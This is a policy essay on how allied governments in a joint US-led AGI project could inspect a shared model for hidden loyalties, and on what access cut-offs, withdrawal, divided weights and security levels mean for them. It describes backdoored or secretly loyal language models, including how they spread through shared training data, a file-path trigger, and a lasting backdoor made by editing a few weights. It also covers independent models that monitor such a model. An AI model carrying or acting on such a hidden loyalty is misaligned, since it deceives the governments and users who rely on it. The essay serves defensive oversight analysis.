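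Independence also matters when partners compare the answers of two finished models. The usual argument is that separately built models should not share a secret loyalty, because someone would have to plant it in each of them, and one actor is unlikely to have gained access to every developer's training. This seems right for an insider who tampers with one project's private data, but for several reasons it is less convincing for allies.

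Developers draw on much of the same public web, so text planted online could affect both models. Many developers also use existing models to write or grade training data, which is how the preference for Britain spread in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments. A partner that trained on the shared model's answers to save money could give its own model the loyalty it was trying to detect. The leading government also has intelligence services, and the partner's project would be an obvious target for them, particularly if the partner's engineers used the leading country's cloud services and software.

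The loyalties in the partner's model and the shared model are uncorrelated only if the partner has worked to keep the two models independent. It would need to collect its own data, exclude text written by the shared model or related models, use separate staff, and have security good enough to keep an ally out. Even then, both models might share unintended biases from the English-language internet, so their agreement would not show that either was neutral.

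Disagreement between the models is easier to use, but inspectors need many examples of it. Suppose a partner asks both models 1,000 policy questions, and two honest models would disagree on 100 of them, half in each direction. A loyalty that slants ten more answers towards Washington changes the split from 50–50 to 60–50, which chance often produces. With 10,000 questions and the same rate of slanting, the split becomes 600–500, about three standard deviations from even and hard to attribute to chance. Honest models trained on different data might not split evenly, so the partner should record how the two models disagree from the beginning and look for a change when a new version of the shared model arrives.

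This test would probably miss a loyalty with a narrow trigger. An independent model would be more useful if it monitored the shared model's work continuously. If it checked every command before execution, it could stop the file-path backdoor even if the trigger were unknown, because it would only have to detect that the agent was about to run an unknown program from the internet. The same model could screen training data and check the project's logs of instructions.

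### What an independent model would cost

A useful yardstick is the competition the European Commission launched in February 2026 to train a European frontier model with at least 400 billion weights. EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that buys and shares Europe's public supercomputers, set the prize at up to 2.5 per cent of its computing capacity for one year. Domyn (2026), the company that leads the winning consortium, EUROPA, calls this one of the largest allocations of AI computing the European Union has ever made. The consortium plans an open model in all 24 official EU languages. A government could use it to check someone else's model, though it is not meant for that.

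The award is smaller than it sounds. EuroHPC had roughly 57,000 AI chips installed or on the way in early 2026, so 2.5 per cent is about 1,400 chips, or 12.6 million chip-hours over a year. OpenEuroLLM (2025), another European project, had already received a similar amount, 10 million chip-hours or more. If every chip could do 10¹⁵ operations a second and training ran at 40 per cent of that speed, the share ordinary software reached on a single machine in Gensyn's tests, the total would be about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Many of EuroHPC's chips are older and slower, so the real figure is probably lower.

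On Belfield's figure, this is slightly less compute than it took to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Better methods and data should still make EUROPA's model considerably more capable than GPT-4. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per word fragment, the compute would be enough to train a model on about 7.5 trillion fragments if it used all of its 400 billion weights for each one. EuroHPC recommends a design that uses only some of the weights at once, which would allow the same compute to process more text.

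A shared AGI model would need far more computation. MacAskill's draft would require a member to get permission for a separate run above 10²⁷ operations. If training the shared model took that many operations, it would need about 690 million chip-hours on the same assumptions. The table compares the options, assuming a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour.

| What the partner does | Chip-hours | Cost | Time on EUROPA's share of chips |
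|---|---|---|---|
| Runs Choi and colleagues' cheap checks | 9 million | $23 million | 9 months |
| Trains an independent model of EUROPA's size | 12.6 million | $31 million | 1 year |
| Re-runs a tenth of the shared run | 69 million | $170 million | 5½ years |
| Re-runs all of it, or trains an independent model of equal size | 690 million | $1.7 billion | 55 years |

These are the costs of a single successful run. Failed runs, experiments, data and staff would add to them, as would the slowdown if the members wanted exact repetition. For a rich country, the money looks manageable compared with a defence budget. Finding enough chips in one place is harder. The computing researcher Glenn Lockwood describes a French bid for one of the EU's planned "gigafactories" that would eventually have the equivalent of 288,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site of that size could do 10²⁷ operations in about a hundred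 days if it did nothing else. The EU has budgeted €20 billion in total for up to five such sites. If the shared project released a new model every six months, a partner that began training its copy on the day of release would finish just over halfway through that model's life.

Few partners would therefore have an independent model as good as the shared one, and a weaker model gives less protection. It could still detect a strange download, an unexplained instruction in a log or a crude slant in a training example, because recognising such things takes less skill than producing good work. But it would be an unreliable check on difficult questions. If the shared model recommended conceding a point in a negotiation and the weaker model disagreed, an official would have to decide whether the shared model had been tampered with or was simply better at judging the question. She would probably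 trust the more capable model, which would usually be the right choice.

A weaker copy would also be useless for checking whether a partner had been given a deliberately worse version of the shared model, because to be sure, the partner would need a model at least as good as the full one. Nor could a weaker copy properly check the shared project's own AI research, since the designs and code might be too advanced for it.

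Partners could train a stronger copy together. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, considers what it would take for middle powers to build their own frontier model, though his goal is independence rather than inspection. He argues that none of them could pay for it alone, and that Europe lacks both a frontier company and the compute to train a model. He would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join against American wishes. Of the eight allied founders in MacAskill's draft, that leaves Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia. If one of the four hosted the machines and supplied most of the engineers, the other three would have to inspect its work too.

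## What if the leading government cuts partners off, or a partner leaves?

A partner needs weights, records or chips to examine the shared model, repeat its training or build another model for comparison. The leading government may control these and could withdraw them when the partner starts asking awkward questions. The partner could then protest or leave, but the threat of leaving would restrain the leading government only if a departure did it real damage. The best evidence of how governments would act in such a dispute comes from 2026, when the US government twice restricted foreigners' access to American models, and from US allies' much longer experience with shared American weapons technology.

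### Access to American models in 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations. The recipients included power, water and healthcare bodies in more than 15 countries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. In June Anthropic released two successors. Mythos 5 again had limited distribution, while Fable 5 was a version of the same model for the general public, with stronger safeguards.

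On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both new models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the software flaws found using this method minor. To ensure it complied, the company switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

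The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls also applied to foreigners inside the United States. In a joint project, a similar order could cut off ministries abroad and also stop allied engineers and inspectors at the main site from opening the model.

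The order made no exception for close allies. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined both Mythos and Fable before their release. Another speaker in the debate, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes. Partners could not negotiate, or even copy their records, in that time.

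Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, were meeting in France that week. Several delegations discussed with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, a plan to let "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners might be countries or companies. But American organisations got access back first. On 26 June Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

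Four days later the US government lifted the controls entirely. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which listed the company's promises to the US government, including one to work with it on the release of future models. Anthropic did not make these promises to the allies.

The suspension lasted 18 days. American customers also lost the models for the first 14 days, because Anthropic did not try to separate its users by nationality. This suggests that partners would have modest protection if all members used the shared model through one system that nobody could easily divide, since a government that cut off its allies would also cut off its own ministries. However, that government would probably build a way to separate users before it needed one.

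### The British inspectors

The second dispute bears more directly on inspection. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the AI Security Institute, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official called it existing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

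The request was for a delay, not a permanent ban. The institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It is unclear who kept Mythos 5.1 from the British. Anthropic said only that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit models, while Mint's account suggests it was following the White House's request. Partners in a joint project could face the same uncertainty if the contractor and the leading government each blamed the other for a missing file.

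On 11 October a British newspaper reported that Washington had reversed the request. The White House and the companies did not immediately confirm it. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, but the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The September reports had not mentioned Google, so his announcement does not show whether OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing everything. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that Britain had worked with Washington and the developers for weeks "to retain access". In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he sounds confident about the latest models but cautious about the future. He says that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

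Allied access has widened since then. In November OpenAI announced it was giving NATO's core institutions access to advanced models for cyber defence. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that NATO had already used up to 300 billion word fragments a month for cyber defence. The more the alliance relies on such models, the more a suspension would hurt it.

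These disputes concerned private companies' products, which the British institute tested under voluntary agreements. A treaty that guaranteed inspection would make a similar order harder to defend and give allies grounds for complaint. Its effect beyond that would depend partly on American law, as Britain discovered in 1946.

### The McMahon Act and the F-35

At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb, and that neither country would use it against a third without the other's consent. British scientists joined the laboratory at Los Alamos. Under a second memorandum, in September 1944, full collaboration was to continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. Both documents were secret, and most of Congress did not know about them.

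Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. It prohibited sharing information about nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel with any foreign country, including Britain. Few of its supporters knew they were breaking a promise. They would have known if the promise had been a public treaty, but a treaty wouldn't have bound later Congresses. In American courts a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, even though the treaty still binds the country internationally.

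Britain still had some leverage, since it and the United States jointly bought uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it agreed to let the United States have the Congo's output for two years, and gave up its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. In return it got information in a limited number of technical areas, but not on how to build a weapon. Britain also had scientists who remembered their work at Los Alamos. One of them, William Penney, led the work on Britain's own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. The United States restored broad nuclear cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

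The exclusion lasted twelve years, and Britain ended it partly by showing that it could manage alone. An ally shut out of an AGI project might not have that long, and it would start from further behind if it had stopped training frontier models in order to join, as MacAskill's draft requires.

The F-35 fighter, Belfield's model for an allied AI partnership, shows that a partner can stay in a programme without getting the access it wants. Britain contributed about $2 billion to development, more than any other foreign partner. In 2006 its defence procurement minister told American senators that Britain might not buy the jets unless it could operate and maintain them independently. Bush and Blair then announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain its jets with "operational sovereignty". But in 2009 an American programme official said that no partner would receive the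 jet's source code.

Partners can prepare mission data, the files that help an aircraft recognise the radars and weapons it meets. Britain, Australia and Canada share a laboratory for this at an air base in Florida. They can adapt the aircraft to their own needs there, but cannot check the whole program for hidden behaviour. Similarly, a member that could post-train a shared AI model through the leading government's servers, without holding the weights, could adapt the model but not fully check it for hidden behaviour.

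In March 2025, after Washington had paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, some Europeans worried that the F-35 contained an American kill switch. The programme office denied it, but a government can still ground a foreign fleet more slowly by withholding spare parts and software updates. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that Britain run frontier AI models on machines in Britain to protect itself against a "foreign kill switch". Britain could then keep using a model after a cut-off, and inspectors could keep studying it. But Britain would not receive the next model, and the old one would soon fall behind.

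### Dividing the machines and the weights

MacAskill's plan would protect allies physically as well as legally if the leading government tried to take the project for itself. The machines would be in several countries, switches could turn them off, and the leading government could not unlock the weights alone. Forethought's example of such an attempt is the United States taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI.

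Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The treaty text leaves a small loophole, because it places the second half in "a Founding Member country or countries", which could include the United States. If the eight allies divided their half equally, each would host 6.25 per cent of the total, an eighth of the American share. If the United States seized its half, it could still finish a training run, but one that took 100 days on all the machines would take about 200, or less if it requisitioned commercial data centres. The allies could match it only by linking eight sites or by putting their half in one place, which would give the ally hosting it the opportunity to tamper.

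A site's location also matters less if the leading government can give orders to its staff. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Anthropic is considering Australia, among other countries, as a second site for training its models. An order like the one in June would bar Australian engineers from using the restricted models even in a data centre outside Canberra. A joint project's foreign sites would need to answer to the host country or to all the members, not to an American company alone.

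The kill switches are harder to judge because MacAskill says only that the leaders of all founding members would have access to them. If any one leader could use them, New Zealand could stop the project. That would give small members power, but it would increase the risk of mistakes, hacking and blackmail. If each of nine independent switches had a 1 per cent chance of wrongful use in a year, the chance of at least one wrongful use that year would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or nearly 9 per cent. If all nine leaders had to act together, the United States could block any shutdown directed against it. Requiring four of the nine might be a reasonable compromise.

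A switch would also have to work inside a building that the other side controlled, where soldiers could cut the cable that carries an off signal. Chips that stop unless they regularly receive a new signed permission would avoid that problem, since cutting the cable would stop them too. But engineers with physical access to the chips and enough time might disable the mechanism. And because most advanced AI chips are American designs, allies would have to check that the switch worked.

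Divided weights rely on cryptography more than on buildings. The project would encrypt the model, give each founder a part, and make it impossible to unlock unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill adds "if technically feasible". For stored weights it is. The simplest way is to encrypt the file with a key, K, and divide the key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the project chooses five random numbers and forms

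f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

doing the arithmetic modulo a large prime number. Founder 1 receives f(1), founder 2 receives f(2), and so on. Any six of these values determine the whole curve, and therefore f(0), which is K. Five values are consistent with every possible key, so five founders together learn nothing.

The United States would need five allies to unlock the stored model, and any four founders could block this by refusing. The same rule would let six allies unlock it without the United States. The United States would probably want unlocking to require its participation. This is easy to arrange, but it would give the United States a veto over every later use of the stored copy, including an inspection.

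Encryption protects a file only while nobody is using it. The chips must read and change the weights at every step of training, and read them again whenever the model answers a request. Whoever controls the machines at those times may be able to copy the weights before the project divides them, or after six founders have unlocked them. Some chips can keep their working memory encrypted, which would make copying harder, but the allies would then depend on the chip's design and manufacturer.

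| Safeguard | How it hinders seizure | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in several countries | A government that takes the sites on its own soil gets only part of the computing capacity | Tampering by a host during training |
| Kill switches | Allies can stop the machines, if the switches work | Use of weights that someone has already copied elsewhere |
| Divided weights | No government can unlock the stored model alone | Copying while the model runs, or tampering before division |

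None of the three measures would stop a secret loyalty added during post-training. The project would encrypt and divide the altered weights, and six founders could later agree unanimously to unlock a disloyal model. The allies would have no reason to use a kill switch against tampering they had not noticed.

Dividing the weights could even obstruct a later inspection. If the Dutch government wanted to examine the stored model for a hidden loyalty, it would need five other founders to help unlock it. The United States and three friendly governments could then block the examination without seizing anything. Members should inspect the weights before dividing them, and agree in advance that an accredited inspector can have the stored copy unlocked inside a secure facility. Division would then help inspectors, because no single government could alter or destroy the evidence.

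### What a departing partner could take or withhold

How much a partner's departure would hurt the project depends on what that partner contributes. Losing its money would matter little. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the eight allied founders together paid 15 per cent of that, they would contribute $150 billion, or about $19 billion each on average. The United States or new investors could probably replace one partner's contribution, though perhaps not all eight at short notice.

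Staff would be harder to replace while people do most of the research. An ally could forbid its citizens to work for the project, one of the threats MacAskill lists, but some would stay, particularly if they had moved their families to California. In June the US government showed that it was prepared to go without foreign employees on Anthropic's best models for a short time. Staff who went home could take their knowledge with them, as Penney did, subject to secrecy laws and any agreements they had signed.

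A partner that held the complete weights could leave with a working model, and the leading government would have no sure way to make it delete them. This is an argument for giving allies the weights, and also the reason Washington would resist. A partner that held only its part of a key would leave with nothing usable. If one of nine founders took its part away, the other eight could still unlock the model. If four took theirs, the remaining five could not unlock it, but they could keep using any copy already running.

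The allies' strongest leverage is over the supply of chips, though some measures would take effect sooner than others. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Refusing to deliver new machines would mainly reduce chip production a year or more later, while refusing to maintain existing ones would disrupt production sooner. South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need, so an interruption in that supply could delay new chips within months. None of these measures would disable chips the project already had. The United States could retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources developed in California.

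Governments might also close their markets to the project's products. For Germany and the Netherlands, the European Union would normally make that decision, because it controls its members' trade policy. Closing markets would take time and deny their own companies a technology their competitors had. MacAskill also lists supplying China instead, and even cyberattacks and military strikes. Washington might not believe a threat to supply China from Japan or Australia, since they joined an American project partly because they fear China.

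Recent diplomacy has moved the other way. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany and the Netherlands were expected to follow. All four of MacAskill's chip-making founders would then have endorsed "diversified and trusted" supply chains. Diversification protects every member from a hostile supplier, but it gives each ally less leverage from withholding what it makes. The allies could reasonably have asked for guaranteed access to models in return.

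### Why the threat weakens with time

MacAskill lists these threats as ways to persuade the United States to form an international project. He argues that they need not be very credible, because the allies would ask for little and the United States would still control most decisions. That seems reasonable before the agreement, but the allies' position weakens once they have paid their first contributions, sent their engineers, promised their chips and stopped their own frontier training. Economists call something similar an obsolescing bargain, a term they first used for mining companies that lost bargaining power with a host government once they had dug the mine.

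Suppose the leading government is L months ahead of its nearest rival. If its allies leave, the project loses d months, and the help they give the rival gains it another g months. The lead that remains is

R = L − d − g.

With invented figures, the threat might develop like this:

| Stage of the project | Lead (L) | Delay (d) | Gain to rival (g) | Lead left (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the research | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months | −6 months |
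| AI does about half | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| AI does nearly all | 24 months | 2 months | 1 month | 21 months |

In the first row, the leading government falls out of first place if it loses its allies. In the last row, losing them barely affects it because its lead is larger and the resulting delay is shorter. The delay shrinks because AI systems replace the foreign researchers and the project has stockpiled chips. By then its allies may depend on the model for their own defence, so leaving would hurt them more than it would hurt the government they were trying to restrain.

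The trend could be slower than this, or reverse for a while. An AGI project might need far more chips than it had stored, which would preserve Dutch and Korean leverage after the foreign researchers were no longer needed. A rival whose own AI had begun to speed up its research might quickly close a gap of several months. MacAskill thinks allies would be willing to take more extreme steps if they believed superintelligence was near and they might lose all power. But he thinks American leaders would accept much larger losses in that situation, so it is hard to say which side would give way.

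Belfield's plan calls for funding decisions every one or two years. If AI came to do most of the research within a single funding period, the allies might pay for the last stage at which their money mattered without knowing it was the last. Payments tied to technical milestones would protect them better, for instance if they had to approve a further payment before AI systems could take over a given share of the research.

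Inspection also depends on this leverage. A leading government that no longer needed its allies could refuse their inspectors without losing much, and the allies would have to decide whether suspicion alone justified leaving.

### Terms for leaving

MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause. Existing treaties could supply one, but their terms differ widely. A country can leave NATO a year after giving notice. It can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after three months if it explains which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Agreements to build something expensive together tend to be stricter. Those behind ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, and the International Space Station are closer to what an AGI project would need.

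| Agreement | When a member may leave | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | One year after notice | The treaty sets no exit payment |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months after notice with reasons | The treaty does not itself make the leaver return nuclear technology |
| ITER | Only after the agreement has been in force for ten years, and the host may not leave | The leaver still owes its contribution to construction |
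| International Space Station | After at least one year's notice | Canada would have to help the United States keep using the Canadian equipment |

The space station agreement contains the most awkward precedent for allies that supply something essential. Canada provided the robotic arm, which the partners considered essential, so it promised that if it withdrew, it would hand over the hardware, drawings, software and spare parts needed to keep the equipment working. Washington might ask the Netherlands for a similar promise about lithography machines. If the Dutch agreed, they would give up most of their leverage by signing. ITER's rule that the host may not leave looks better for allies, although a host that stays can still stop answering its partners' questions.

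Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme shows how little written terms may protect a partner after a serious quarrel. Turkey joined in 2002, invested more than $1 billion and planned to buy about 100 aircraft. Its companies made over 900 of the parts. In July 2019 Turkey began to receive a Russian air defence system, which Washington feared would help Russia learn to detect the F-35. Within a week, the White House announced that Turkey could not remain in the programme. Turkish pilots training in the United States had to go home, and the jets already built for Turkey stayed there. In 2021 the other partners continued under a new memorandum that excluded Turkey.

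American officials estimated that replacing the Turkish suppliers would cost $500–600 million, a tiny fraction of the programme's total cost. Replacing them took longer than planned, and American contractors kept buying some Turkish parts for a few years. Turkey's place in the supply chain therefore delayed a complete break but did not save its membership. Its choice of a Russian system also made it easy for the other partners to side with Washington. An ally expelled from an AI project for demanding an inspection might get more sympathy, but the others would still have to weigh that sympathy against their own access to the model.

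A withdrawal clause for a shared model should therefore also cover expulsion. It could let a member keep the last version its inspectors approved, and the saved versions and records needed to investigate earlier tampering. It could also let a member suspend its payments and deliveries during a dispute over inspection, so that it did not have to choose between leaving and doing nothing. Washington would want strict limits on both rights, because a member could invent a dispute to avoid paying, or leave just to keep the weights.

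The allies would have more leverage if they agreed beforehand to suspend their contributions together. MacAskill recommends that they form a coalition before negotiating with the United States. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* describes a small step towards closer cooperation, a partnership under which Britain and Canada will share sensitive information through intelligence channels and explore joint tests of AI models. This is still far from a promise to halt chip deliveries if Washington turns away another ally's inspector. South Korea and Japan, which make some of the components hardest to replace, also rely on American troops for their defence.

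## What does mutual inspection cost in secrecy and speed?

Even a leading government with nothing to hide has two legitimate reasons to refuse inspection. Inspectors might leak the model, and a rival can use the weeks an inspection takes to catch up. A government with something to hide would give the same reasons, so allies need a rough estimate of the risk of a leak and the effect of the delay.

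### What inspectors would learn

Even a partner that can only send questions to the model gets valuable information from its answers. A developer can use those answers to train a new model, a technique called distillation. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that three American security agencies accuse China-based companies of doing this to leading US models. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that researchers have recovered parts of one OpenAI model by querying it. A thorough search for a secret loyalty could take 100,000 conversations, and the transcripts would be useful for copying the model.

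Stolen weights are worse, because the thief gets the finished model and can use it without restrictions or monitoring. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand word fragments.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights, because a leading model's weights fill terabytes while a valuable training trick may fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, consulted 20 experts, who warned that such a trick could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A thief needs chips and engineers to use it, but can then apply it to every later model. The main defence they recommend is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know the whole method. This conflicts with inspection, because someone looking for tampering has to trace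 the process from the data through the code to the finished model, and may end up knowing more of the method than most of the engineers.

Much of the training data comes from the public web, so the project mainly needs to protect how it selected and filtered that data. Intelligence material is more sensitive, because a single report can give away an agent or a tapped line. Governments usually share such material on condition that nobody passes it on without their consent. If Britain supplied intelligence reports for training, the United States would need British consent to show them to a Dutch inspector. Inspection would also expose the partners' own secrets, since inspectors could see from logs of ministries' requests what each government was worried about.

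### Five levels of security

RAND sorted defences for model weights into five levels, according to the attackers they should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
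| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being, and Belfield wrote that no company met even SL3. Companies have since improved, though the available estimates are informal. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, puts most of them between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5. The task force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati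 and colleagues, 2026), came out in March.

How much inspectors add to the risk of theft depends on the project's security level. At SL3, a determined foreign state could probably steal the weights anyway, so a few vetted inspectors from allied countries would make little difference. At SL5, that state might find it easiest to steal the weights through the inspectors. The secrecy argument against inspection therefore gets stronger as the project's other defences improve.

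RAND's experts disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If the limit were 30 and each of nine governments sent three inspectors, only three places would remain for the people who build the model. Software that let inspectors run tests but not copy the weights would ease the problem.

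Giving each partner its own copy is harder to reconcile with high security. The draft standard requires machines with direct access to the weights to be in a sealed area within a single building, and large transfers between such areas to travel on encrypted physical media. Every ally with a copy would need such a building, and an attacker would choose the weakest one. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their single-building rule might make it impossible to spread one training run over several sites. MacAskill's plan to put half the machines outside the United States would then be hard to combine with SL5, at least for training.

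### Fuchs and Khan

The best-known leak from an allied weapons project came from Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. He began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1941, while working on British atomic research. He went to the United States with the British mission in December 1943 and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. British security officials had cleared him, and the Americans relied on their word. In June 1945 he gave his Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design, and a common estimate is that espionage saved Soviet scientists a year or two.

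Los Alamos monitored its staff's contact with the outside world, but scientists inside talked fairly freely, and Fuchs could carry what he learned out in his head. When Britain arrested him in February 1950, it was discussing with the United States whether to resume nuclear cooperation, and the scandal helped end the talks. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, also gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, so excluding the British would not have kept it secret.

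Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco to enrich uranium together in centrifuges. In 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who never worked for any of the three governments, took a job in Amsterdam with a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. He visited the enrichment plant at Almelo although he lacked the clearance for it. In 1974 his employer had him help translate German centrifuge designs, which gave him access to another partner's most advanced work. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and used what he had learned to build its enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

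Neither man was an inspector, and their months or years of productive work probably gave them more opportunities than a short inspection would. But both cases show how a government in a partnership can end up relying on vetting it did not do, sometimes of people it has never heard of. AI companies have similar trouble with suppliers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April 2026 outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor. In October, thezvi reported in *AI #192* that security testers had got into Anthropic's internal messaging system through third-party flaws.

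Vetting would be slow if each member insisted on checking every inspector itself. A standard US background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers. If the project released a model every six months and a check took a year, an inspector would have to apply two releases before the model she was going to examine. Members would therefore need to clear a pool of people in advance, including translators and technicians.

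### Access to read and access to change

An inspector who can only read the weights might steal them but cannot tamper with them. Engineers in the training team can do both, as can anyone who holds a separate copy, although changes to that copy affect only the people who use it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery needed only a public dataset and one rented chip to plant a backdoor in a small open model. It also describes an experiment in which researchers created a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's weights.

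Member governments that put their own staff in the training team to watch the leading government also give themselves a way to tamper with the model, which makes blame harder to assign. If inspectors later found that the model had a hidden loyalty to Washington, the US government could claim that an ally had planted it to discredit the project.

Inspectors usually do not need the power to make changes, but a doctored analysis program running next to the weights could still copy or alter them. The draft SL5 standard would allow only tested and signed code in the sealed area and require two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models. A joint project could require those two people to come from different governments. The two-person rule, meant to stop theft, would then also make secret tampering harder, because the tamperer would need a foreign accomplice or a colleague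 who did not understand what she was approving.

### Where the delay would fall

A four-week inspection can cause very different delays, depending on what has to wait for it. If only the release to ministries waits, they receive each version four weeks late. The developers can meanwhile use the finished model to build the next one, so the project keeps its lead over rivals.

If the developers have to wait as well, the delays add up. A project that would otherwise produce a new generation every 26 weeks would need 30, putting it 16 weeks behind schedule after four generations. But this wait would protect allies best, because it comes before a disloyal model can influence its successor.

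Checks can also interrupt a training run. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends reports at regular intervals and whenever effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, has grown by a set factor. It also recommends formal checkpoints at which the team must show that it is safe to continue. The paper bases the reporting rule on thresholds set by OpenAI (every doubling), Anthropic (four times) and Google DeepMind (six times). If a new model used ten times the effective compute of the last, a check at every doubling would mean three checks during the run, while either of the other thresholds would mean one.

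Stopping the machines for each check would be expensive. On a site with 288,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, an idle week would cost about $120 million. But inspectors can usually examine a saved version of the model while training continues, and the project can go back to that version if they find something. Delays then come mainly from real problems, or from false alarms that take time to resolve. Partners can also check most of the data before the run starts and repeat segments of the run while later ones are still in progress, which leaves less to check at the end.

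Deciding jointly whether a suspicious result is serious could take longer than the inspection, because nine governments may each want to consult their own experts. Intelsat's members could argue over a contract for sixty days before the voting threshold fell. An AGI project with the same rule could lose that much time to one disputed finding. The American majority in MacAskill's draft is meant partly to avoid such delays.

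Better communication would solve only part of this problem. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a US system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. But it carried warnings to one president, who could act without asking eight other governments. Governments in a joint project would save more time by agreeing beforehand which findings automatically stop the work, and for how long.

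### Weeks of inspection against months of lead

AI is improving quickly enough for these delays to matter. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, where they previously doubled every eight. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. If capabilities keep doubling every four months (about 17.3 weeks), they grow by a factor of 2^(w/17.3) during a delay of w weeks.

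| Time spent waiting | Growth in capabilities on benchmarks | Share of a 6½-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8% | 7% |
| 4 weeks | 17% | 14% |
| 8 weeks | 38% | 28% |
| 12 weeks | 62% | 43% |

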